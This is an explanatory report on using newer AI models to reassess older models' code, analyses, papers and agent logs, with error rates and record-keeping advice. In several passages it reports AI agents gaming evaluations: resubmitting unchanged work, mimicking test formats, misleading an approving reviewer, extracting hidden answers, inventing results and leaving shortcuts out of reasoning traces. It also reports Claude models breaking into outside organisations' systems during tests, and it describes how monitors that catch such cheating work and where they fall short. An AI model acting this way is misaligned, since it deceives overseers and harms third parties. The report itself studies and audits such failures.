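A later scan often uses more computing time and better tools as well as a newer model. More runs alone can make a large difference. If a model has a chance *p* of finding a flaw in one run, its chance of finding the flaw at least once in *k* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that finds a flaw in 5% of runs has about a 40% chance of finding it at least once in ten runs. Someone who compared one run of an old model with ten runs of a new one could therefore see the new model find eight times as many such flaws, even if the two models were equally good. Extra runs don't help with a flaw that the model cannot detect.

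Results also depend on the software around the model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, tested Mythos on more than 50 of its own code repositories. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that one agent working alone can usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line codebase. Cloudflare built a harness, a program that divides the job into many narrow searches and manages the results. With this harness, other frontier models found "a fair number" of the same bugs as Mythos, but they were weaker at combining small flaws into a serious attack and proving that it worked.

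Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.6 and the early version of Mythos could turn a known crash into a working attack. It gave both models the same 50 known flaws in Firefox 147, with five attempts at each. Mythos succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in two. Since the targets and the number of attempts were the same, much of that difference probably comes from the models. But the test measures how well they exploit a flaw that someone has already found, and Anthropic ran it with some of the browser's defences removed. This ability is useful in a reassessment because a working demonstration proves that a fault is real, so people don't have to read the code to settle the question.

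Older and smaller models can sometimes find a flaw once someone has narrowed the search. The security company AISLE showed eight models the function containing a flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight found it. The Decoder reports less consistent results for a flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. In separate tests by Vidoc Security, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

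Finding a bug is harder when a model is told only which file to examine. In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", a programmer tested other models on nine bugs that Mythos had found. He chose bugs that probably became public after the models' training data ended, and confirmed that several models could identify each one when he pointed it out. Without that help, GPT-5.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo each found four of the nine, among the best results. More elaborate agent software didn't improve the models' scores. He ran each model only once per bug, and the test favoured Mythos because it included only bugs that Mythos had found.

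An older model can also catch a bug that a newer one misses. In *I Tested Claude Fable 5 Against Private Benchmarks It Has Never Seen*, Khallad found one bug, in a small set taken from real projects, that Sonnet 4.6 caught and Fable 5 did not. When the company switches to Sonnet 5.5, it should keep any unresolved bug reports from the old model, since the new one may not find those bugs again.

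## Reviews of past work in real use

Companies and researchers have also reviewed their own past work, including merged code, finished papers and AI agent logs. These reviews are closer than tests on selected bugs to what the company in the example wants to do. But the people who ran them seldom had a complete list of the errors, so the catch rate is unknown for most of the reviews.

### Bugs behind past incidents

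*When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into production in May 2026. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's code and other software generated some of the remaining lines. A Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this kind of review, applied to every change, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

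Anthropic credits the tool with catching mistakes that its engineers missed in their own code. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the faulty code earlier models wrote, or which model did the reviewing, so the 80% figure doesn't show that a newer Claude was catching an older Claude's bugs.

An incident is unusually good evidence that a bug was real. But the analysis leaves out bugs that never caused an incident, and those it includes had got past the engineers and their tests, so they may be harder to find than most. Anthropic also doesn't explain what counted as catching a bug, which matters because a comment that names the fault is more useful than one of ten vague warnings about the same change.

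Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the analysis, and it gives no false alarm rate. That rate matters most when serious bugs are rare. If, for example, 100 of 100,000 changes led to incidents, and the reviewer flagged 33 of those and 5% of the other changes, fewer than 1% of its flags would point to a bug that caused an incident. Some of the other flags would point to real bugs that did no visible harm.

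Anthropic also reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. This is the kind of cleanup that people who favour leaving repairs to later models have in mind. The error count is a good independent check on the fixes, but it doesn't show whether they broke anything else.

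Anthropic has used Claude to judge work that has no such count. One Claude model grades coding sessions and counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session with a mistake that both the user and the judge missed would still count as a success, so the 76% does not measure how much of the work was sound.

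In another analysis, Anthropic picked 129 moments from stored research sessions from early 2026 at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. This Claude preferred Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time and those of the newer Mythos Preview 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time.

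The newer model did better on the same records, but the choice of records made a larger difference than the choice of model. If the company sends Sonnet 5.5 only the projects that went badly, the model will probably look much better than it would on the whole archive.

### Papers that passed every technical check

Unlike a bug that crashes a service, a conclusion that doesn't follow from its evidence may never cause a visible failure, so someone who knows the subject has to read the report. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and web access. Researchers who had written the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as they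 would a conference submission.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a tabular model was built to handle. The first paper scored 2 out of 6 and the second scored 1, both clear rejections.

The experts' objections are relevant to the company's old data analyses. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and written code that reproduced their results, so rerunning everything would probably have found few errors. The experts objected to the choices behind the experiments. One agent tested a few hand-picked personality traits. The other tried several signals for detecting unusual data and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work.

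The experts may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, anonymous peer review would not have been much more reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

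Models reviewed the same papers. While writing, each agent could send its draft to another copy of Opus 4.8 that saw only the finished document and a review form, and to three outside reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues compared the last of the Opus reviews with the experts' reviews and found that they overlapped a good deal:

| Paper | Expert's criticism | Opus 4.8's criticism |
|---|---|---|
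| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | One measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of wordiness |
| Personas | The writing hides what the agent did and found | One 40-line passage argues with imaginary reviewers |
| Unusual data | A few failures don't prove that nothing would work | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish the negative result |
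| Unusual data | The paper adds little to earlier work | The result is weak and largely confirms what people expected |

The models were worse at telling which faults mattered. The experts treated the choice of data as a fatal flaw, while the Opus reviews listed it among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. The Opus reviews were also too generous, mostly recommending a "weak reject". One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. The company could have the same problem if Sonnet 5.5 reviews an old report and lists the flaw that invalidates it 23rd among 40 comments.

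The Opus reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but this doesn't show that it could recognise bad research. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have got the same result. They also repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as both author and reviewer, and that reviewer also turned down the drafts.

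In all these cases, the same model wrote the papers and reviewed them in-house. A later model could review the agents' papers mixed with human authors' papers on the same questions, which would show whether it can tell the two groups apart. To avoid contamination, that model's training would have to end before the expert reviews became public.

### Rereading old logs

The agents' logs contained evidence of problems that the finished papers did not record. In five cases, helper agents invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught them all before they reached the final draft. A log contains what the agent was told, the steps it took, what its tools returned and how its answer was graded, so a later reviewer can examine the process as well as the output.

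Reading the logs of past runs can change how their results are judged. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-examined the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether each failure was due to the agent or to a fault in the test. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty. Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

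Removing the faulty tasks nearly doubled the models' average score, from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score is the estimated share of tasks a model would get right five times out of five. On average, the models reliably solved 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the 25 that remained, so they had reliably solved less than 2% of the tasks the researchers removed.

That is consistent with those tasks being broken but doesn't show that they were. The researchers had started by looking for tasks that almost every model failed, and removing such tasks raises the score whether they are broken or just difficult. The case for the new score therefore depends on how well the researchers judged each task.

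This study is one of the few reviews of past work that allow us to calculate both error rates. Using the researchers' own reading as the standard, and counting a faulty task as the error to catch, the results were:

| Reader | Faulty tasks flagged (catch rate) | Sound tasks flagged (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 of 25 (92%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 24 of 25 (96%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
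| A team at Amazon | 20 of 25 (80%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |

The models found nearly all the faulty tasks, but if the researchers had trusted either model alone, they would have thrown out at least nine sound ones. Both models wrongly flagged at least six of the same sound tasks, compared with about four if their mistakes had been independent. Requiring both models to agree would therefore still have left many false alarms.

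The standard is open to question. The researchers did their manual check after seeing the models' flags, which may have influenced them. The Amazon team, whose work they found only afterwards, disagreed with them on nine of the 50 tasks.

The two readers were newer than some of the models in the logs, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and older than others, such as GPT-5.2. The results are broken down by task, not by model, so we can't tell from them whether the readers judged older models more accurately than newer ones.

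Reviewers can also use old logs to answer questions that nobody asked when the work was done. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. Kirgis and colleagues had a model look for runs in which the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same score on the test, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. If the company in the example kept its old customer conversations, it could ask Sonnet 5.5 to search them for unauthorised refunds.

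Some old scores were too high. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues collected logs from 21,730 agent runs and used models to help read the logs from four benchmarks. They found that many agents had looked up the answers online instead of solving the problems. After they had paid for the runs, they also found a serious bug in the software around the agents on an airline test.

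Other scores were too low. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that understated Sonnet 4.5's performance on one set of tasks by 16%, and an overly strict answer key that lowered Opus 4.5's score on another by 17%. They also cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that software maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the AI-written fixes that passed a standard coding test. The company should check how an old score was produced before using it to decide how much to trust an old model.

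Automated log reading is still unreliable enough to need checks like these. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (November 2026) lists among its open problems whether logs contain enough evidence and whether the conclusions people draw from them are valid.

### Cheating that the result does not reveal

Someone rereading logs for cheating has to infer what the agent was trying to do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running Opus 4.8 develop training methods that reduce misbehaviour in other models. The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could inspect by rerunning them. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked each method's code before the agent could run it. After the runs, a monitor searched the full records, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating that the first check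 had missed. It worked in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 5 read each record in chunks and rated every chunk from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (the agent carried out a cheat).
2. The record as a whole received its highest chunk rating. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as an attempt to cheat, even if the attempt failed.
3. Opus 4.8 read each flagged record in full to confirm whether the agent had cheated.

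The third step matters because one mistaken rating is enough to flag a long record. If Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged one honest chunk in 1,000, and each record had 50 chunks, about 5% of honest records, or around 80 of the 1,601, would contain a false alarm.

The monitor found cheating in 39 records, or 2.4%. The paper gives 39 as both the number of flagged records and the number of confirmed ones, so we can't tell how many of Sonnet 5's flags Opus 4.8 rejected.

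The count also depends on Opus 4.8's judgement of its own work. If it excused behaviour that another reader would have called cheating, the true figure would be higher. The first reader, Sonnet 5, was also not a more capable successor. It scores 156 on the capability index that the paper uses, while the early version of Opus 4.8 in one of the paper's experiments scores 158.

The monitor detected these 39 cases but may have missed others. If it caught 70% of all cheating, for example, there would have been about 56 cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could do more damage.

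A reviewer who saw only the finished work would miss most of the confirmed cases. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. The code would look the same if an honest researcher were rerunning the method to check a result. The difference was in the agent's reasoning, and one agent described the repeat as a lottery. In ten cases, the agent built training data that imitated the test's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Some cases fell into more than one category.

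When a reviewer finds cheating, the evaluators have to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluators exclude the 20 tasks it cheated on.

METR (2026) had to make this choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The same runs supported three very different estimates:

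| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which explains much of the uncertainty in the middle row. How the attempts are treated also determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranks behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview or far ahead of it. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, and METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

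METR adds that a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The company needs a similar rule for what counts as wrong before it starts its reassessment, because reviewers who use different rules can report different error rates for the same archive even if they agree on all the facts. For example, if Sonnet 4.5 made a program pass its tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the company should count the program as wrong because it will fail on new inputs.

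### Six runs among 141,006

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a security test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic started reviewing the transcripts of its own security tests two days later, on July 23. Anthropic was looking for tests in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off.

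The review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without authorisation. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the earliest dated back to April and that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed.

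Spot checks would probably have missed all six runs. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including even one of them, and Anthropic would have had to read about 15,400 for an even chance. The company in the example has the same problem with rare but serious faults. A random sample can give it a reasonable estimate of how many files contain ordinary errors, but it has to search every file to find the one that exposes customer data.

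Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports that Anthropic identified the incidents the day after it began its review. Nobody could have read 141,006 transcripts in that time, so software presumably narrowed them down first. This was possible because Anthropic was looking for signs of an internet connection, which are much easier to search for than errors in general. It knew to look for them because of another company's incident. The company in the example could likewise search its archive for faults that other users of Sonnet 4.5 have reported.

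The case is good evidence that old records can reveal serious problems that nobody noticed at the time, but not that newer models are better at finding them. The discovery may have depended more on whether anyone checked for problems than on who or what read the transcripts. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Defense One (2026) that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

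We also don't know how many incidents the review missed. Anthropic searched its own records for one kind of event, and the three incidents are the ones it found and reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published about a month later, says the company was still analysing what had happened and planning an independent review with METR.

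## Records that make later review possible

Anthropic could search for those break-ins only because it had kept the transcripts of its tests. If the company in the example saved only the finished files, Sonnet 5.5 can judge whether they look right, but it often can't determine why a file is wrong or whether other files have the same fault.

### What each record adds

| Record | What a later reviewer can ask | What goes wrong without it |
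|---|---|---|
| The output alone | Does it contradict itself or known facts? | There is nothing to review |
| Instructions and intended specification | Did the model do what someone asked for? | The reviewer guesses the purpose and may flag intended behaviour |
| Inputs, data versions and software environment | Does the work give the same result again? | A changed file or library looks like the model's mistake |
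| Tool calls and logs | What did the model run, and what did it leave out? | Invented tests and discarded runs stay hidden |
| Reasoning trace | Why did the model choose this method? | The reviewer sees the choice but not the assumption behind it |
| Tests or formal proofs | Does the work meet a stated requirement? | The reviewer has to rely on reading |
| The author model's exact version or weights | Does the model make this mistake regularly? | Nobody can measure the model's habits |

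The rows are ordered roughly from the least a company might keep to the most, but some of the most useful records take up little space. Instructions are often only a few lines long, and in Anthropic's bug tests a model found nearly twice as many bugs when it knew the rule the code should obey. The name of the model version fits on one line. If the company learns that Sonnet 4.5 tends to make a particular mistake, it can use that line to find every file the model wrote. Customers can't keep the weights of a closed model, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the developer doesn't give them out.

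The company should keep inputs in their original form, since converting a file can change its meaning. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal model. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of those results and describes an objection that turned out to be mistaken. One condition in the manuscript used a bar over a symbol to indicate the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to give the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it after looking at the typeset original.

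Earlier reviews also need records of what was checked and found. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a confirmed error from a gap in the argument, a missing explanation that a reader could supply, and a check too shallow to support a verdict. If the company's 2025 reviews say only "no problems found", Sonnet 5.5 can't determine which parts of a file the earlier reviewer examined.

### One result, three explanations

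Suppose that in March 2026 Sonnet 4.5 analysed a discount that the company had offered to 500 customers but not to another 500. It reported that 30% of the first group bought again, compared with 24% of the second. Later discounts had no visible effect, so the company asks Sonnet 5.5 what went wrong. At least three explanations would fit:

- **Coding error.** Only 135 of the 500 customers bought again (27%), but the script counted 21 of them twice and got 156 of 521.
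- **Changed dataset.** The script correctly counted 150 of 500, but the company has since deleted 15 purchases that customers returned for a refund.
- **Discarded runs.** The model measured the discount's effect in ten ways, found nothing in nine of them and reported the tenth.

Sonnet 5.5 can write its own version of the script and run both versions on the current data and on a saved copy of the original data. The table shows the repeat-purchase rate it would find for the discount group.

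| Check | Coding error | Changed dataset | Discarded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New script, current data | 27% | 27% | 30% |
| Old script, current data | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| New script, original data | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| Old script, original data | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Log of the work | One analysis | One analysis | Ten analyses, one reported |

If the company kept only the report, Sonnet 5.5 is limited to the first row and can't tell a coding error from a changed dataset. Rerunning the old script can distinguish the two, because it will still give 30% if the script is at fault. If it gives 27%, the dataset may have changed, but Sonnet 4.5 may instead have misreported the script's output, and only the original data can rule out a misreport.

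Rerunning the scripts can't reveal discarded runs, since every result will match the report. The log matters because trying many analyses makes a lucky result more likely. If the discount did nothing and each analysis had a 5% chance of showing an effect, ten independent analyses would have about a 40% chance of showing at least one false effect. The log should also record why each run ended, so a reviewer can tell whether nine discarded runs finished and found nothing, which is evidence about the discount, or crashed because the disk was full, which isn't.

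Keeping a copy of a large dataset for every analysis may cost too much. Storing a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, is cheaper. If the file changes, its hash almost certainly changes too. Sonnet 5.5 could use the hash to detect that the data had changed, but not to recover the deleted purchases.

### Outputs that carry their own check

Some outputs come with evidence that anyone can check without knowing how the author worked. For example, a model that claims 8,051 is not prime can add that it equals 83 × 97. A reviewer can confirm this by multiplying, regardless of which model found the factors or how many wrong guesses came first.

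The company could ask for something similar with each report, such as a script that recalculates every figure from saved data, or the exact passage behind each cited fact. These checks cover less than the multiplication does. In the discount example, a script with the coding error would reproduce the same wrong figure.

Formal proofs are the most thorough outputs of this kind. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the language Lean, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it. Such proofs can still contain placeholders for missing steps or rely on extra assumptions, but a reviewer can search for both automatically. OpenAI's recent mathematical work is a large test of how much these proofs can establish.

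### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. They cover 372 groups of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. The 17 papers are 2.4% of the release, but that isn't an error rate, because one day was far too short to check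 the rest and some of the revisions were minor.

The error spread because two papers used a construction from the third. The company has the same problem if five reports quote the discount result. With a list of which files depend on which others, it would know what to recheck.

OpenAI's corrections leave records that later reviewers can use. Each withdrawn paper carries a note explaining the gap, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), and OpenAI keeps earlier versions public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Researchers could remove the notes and ask a newer model to find the errors, which would test it on an older model's real mistakes. They should do this soon, because future models may be trained on the notes.

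The records of how the model reached its results are much thinner. Free Press Journal and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describe what OpenAI included:

| Record | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| Output | All 722 manuscripts |
| Instructions | No prompts |
| Failed attempts | The number of problems tried, about 4,000, but no account of the failures |
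| Reasoning | Shortened summaries for 10 of the 372 groups |
| Formal proofs | Lean versions of many proofs |
| Author model | Neither its name nor access to it |

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Willison (2026) had pointed out in August that OpenAI's announcement of the ten earlier results gave the cost of each success but not the number of failures.

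Failed attempts matter less here than in the discount example, where nine failed analyses make the tenth less believable, because a proof that Lean has checked is valid however many attempts failed before it. For the results without Lean proofs, the failures would help reviewers estimate how often the model produces a convincing argument that is wrong.

Without access to the model, nobody outside OpenAI can check how it did the work. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as unverified until people can replicate the results with the model. This doubt is about the model's ability, and a correct proof would remain correct even if the model had needed a lot of help.

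Reviewers mostly have to check the unformalised papers by reading them, and some are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking the public model GPT-5.6 Sol about the release. The model dismissed at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". This may be a correct rejection or a false alarm, and readers can't tell which from the verdict alone. A Lean proof would narrow the question to whether the formal statement matches the claimed result.

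### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. If the author translated the claim wrongly, Lean can accept a valid proof of a different claim. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's release. One manuscript's result requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles), but the Lean version omits that requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

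A mismatch can also leave a theorem that proves almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues examined another project with a result about a series of random steps that average zero. The Lean version mistakenly required the size of each step to be known in advance. If a step averages zero and its size is already known, it must be zero, so the theorem covered only the case where every step is zero. Lean accepted the proof because it was valid for that case.

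Qiu and colleagues collected 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects to test whether models could spot such mismatches. GPT-6 Astra proposed the correct answers, and a person decided the cases where it was unsure. The best reviewer, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right on 82.7% of the statements. The paper's published rates imply these counts for two sets of instructions:

| Instructions to GPT-6.1 Sol | Mismatches caught | Faithful statements wrongly flagged |
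|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the statement is faithful | 89 of 110 (81%) | 12 of 86 (14%) |
| Analyse both versions in a set structure first | 101 of 109 (93%) | 39 of 85 (46%) |

If 1,000 of 10,000 statements were mismatched, the short instructions would produce about 2,070 flags and leave an error rate of 2.4%. The longer instructions would lower that rate to 1.5%, but people would have to check about 5,060 flags. The real rates may be worse, because Astra supplied most of the answers and comes from the same developer as GPT-6.1 Sol, and any mistakes the two share would count as correct.

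A correct verdict can also come with a wrong explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 101 mismatches with the longer instructions, and Astra judged its reasons consistent with the reference explanation in 92 of them. In one case, the original result required a number system in which every number has a negative, and the Lean version did not. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected the Lean version for another reason and wrongly claimed that this difference didn't matter, so someone who relied on its explanation would have repaired the wrong part of the statement.

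The researchers found many of their cases by reading the projects' histories, including one change titled as a fix for an empty theorem. They left out several well-known repositories from OpenAI and Anthropic because those had no traceable development history. The company would lose similar evidence if it kept only the final version of each file.

People are building tools that make it easier to compare a Lean theorem with the paper's version. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) lists each assumption in the Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the paper and marks any that the paper leaves unstated, so an author can check the assumptions without reading the Lean proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that finds a short list of Lean statements that might match a theorem, then uses a language model only to judge whether the meanings agree. The company could use PaperFormalizer's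 layout for software, listing each requirement beside the test meant to cover it.

### Does the written argument match the formal proof?

A Lean proof can establish the right theorem and still provide little evidence about whether the argument people read is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level theorem, which states that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, but the original expression is 1.

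When asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. The theorem was true, but the written argument was still wrong. A newer model converting a file from the company's archive could likewise correct an error without reporting it, so the company should ask it to report errors before fixing them.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in OpenAI's most prominent result too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. One lemma in OpenAI's paper limits how sharply the solution of a related equation can vary. The paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives (rates of change) of the input to control *m* derivatives of that solution, while the closest Lean result uses *m* + 5. The Lean result is weaker because it assumes more,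 and it reaches its bound by a different calculation.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and that OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the main theorem stands, but anyone who reuses a lemma from the paper can't rely on the Lean proof to support it.

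The paper also argues that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This claim is about the hardest possible cases, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* shows what a team can do about both problems. In this 2026 project, AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a result in quantum computing. The team recorded the models it used, fixed the software versions, and ran 296 automatic checks for hidden assumptions and unfinished steps. The team and an author of an underlying paper then read the main theorem and every definition it depended on, since Lean couldn't check whether the formal statement matched the intended mathematics.

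### Explanations that mislead

A reasoning trace can reveal things that the output doesn't, as when one of Anthropic's research agents described a repeated submission as a lottery. It can also omit what led to the answer. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in a question, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The company should therefore take seriously any shortcut described in an old trace, but treat the absence of one as only weak evidence that the model took none.

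The author's explanation can also bias the reviewer. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had excluded 40 customers "because their records were incomplete". A reviewer who reads this first may accept the exclusion without looking at the records, while one who hasn't read it may notice that all 40 had stopped buying.

Withholding the explanation altogether would cause false alarms, though, as happened when Claude didn't know that python-dateutil's Easter function was meant to use the Julian calendar. A reasonable compromise is to review each file twice. In the first pass, Sonnet 5.5 sees the instructions, data and output, then records its verdict. In the second, it also sees the author's explanation and must justify any change to that verdict.

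The company can test this on files with known errors. Suppose the first pass catches 70 of 100 errors. After reading the explanations, Sonnet 5.5 finds 12 more but drops nine correct objections. The final total of 73 looks like a small improvement, but the two passes together caught 82. The company would see the nine dropped objections only if it saved the verdicts from both passes. It should run the same test on files without errors to see how many false alarms Sonnet 5.5 drops after reading the explanations.

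A reviewer's instructions can also contain a conclusion. When Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to compare the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code, they told it they were concerned about a particular lemma. Astra agreed there was a mismatch. That agreement adds little by itself, but the researchers also traced the difference through the code, where anyone can check it.

### When the author model is gone

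Before Sonnet 4.5 retires, the company can give it an old task again. A single rerun proves little because a model's answers usually vary between runs. But if the model makes the same mistake in 15 of 20 attempts, the company should look for that mistake in similar files.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore run Sonnet 4.5 again, but the commitment doesn't give customers access to it.

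Open models are easier to preserve because users can save the weights. They also need to save the software that runs the model, its settings, and any tools it used. An old research agent that searched the web would find different pages today, even with the same weights.

### What is required, proposed and tested

Few general rules require anyone to keep the records that a reassessment needs. The EU AI Act comes closest. It will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Providers will also have to keep technical documentation for ten years, which describes the system but not each of its outputs.

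Most of the company's code and internal reports would fall outside the high-risk category. Even for high-risk work, a company that deleted its logs after six months would have none for the first half of a year-old archive.

Several existing standards and formats could organise such records voluntarily:

- W3C PROV, a web standard from 2013, describes how people and software produced a piece of data from earlier data. PROV-AGENT, an extension that researchers proposed in 2025, adds the prompts and responses of AI agents.
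- Agent Trace, a draft format from the coding company Cursor, records which parts of a file came from a model and which model wrote them.
- Signed build records state which source code and process produced a program. The signature lets a reviewer detect later changes to the record.

These formats show where work came from, but not whether it is right. A signed record of the discount analysis could prove that nobody had altered Sonnet 4.5's script, but it would not show that one line counted customers twice.

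Mathematicians have proposed more specific rules for AI-written proofs. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted asked developers to state which model they used, what instructions they gave it and how much computing time it needed, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The group also asked for formal proofs where possible. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* adds that the group proposed publishing all prompts and the agents' reasoning. OpenAI met these requests only in part, and the group did not endorse the results.

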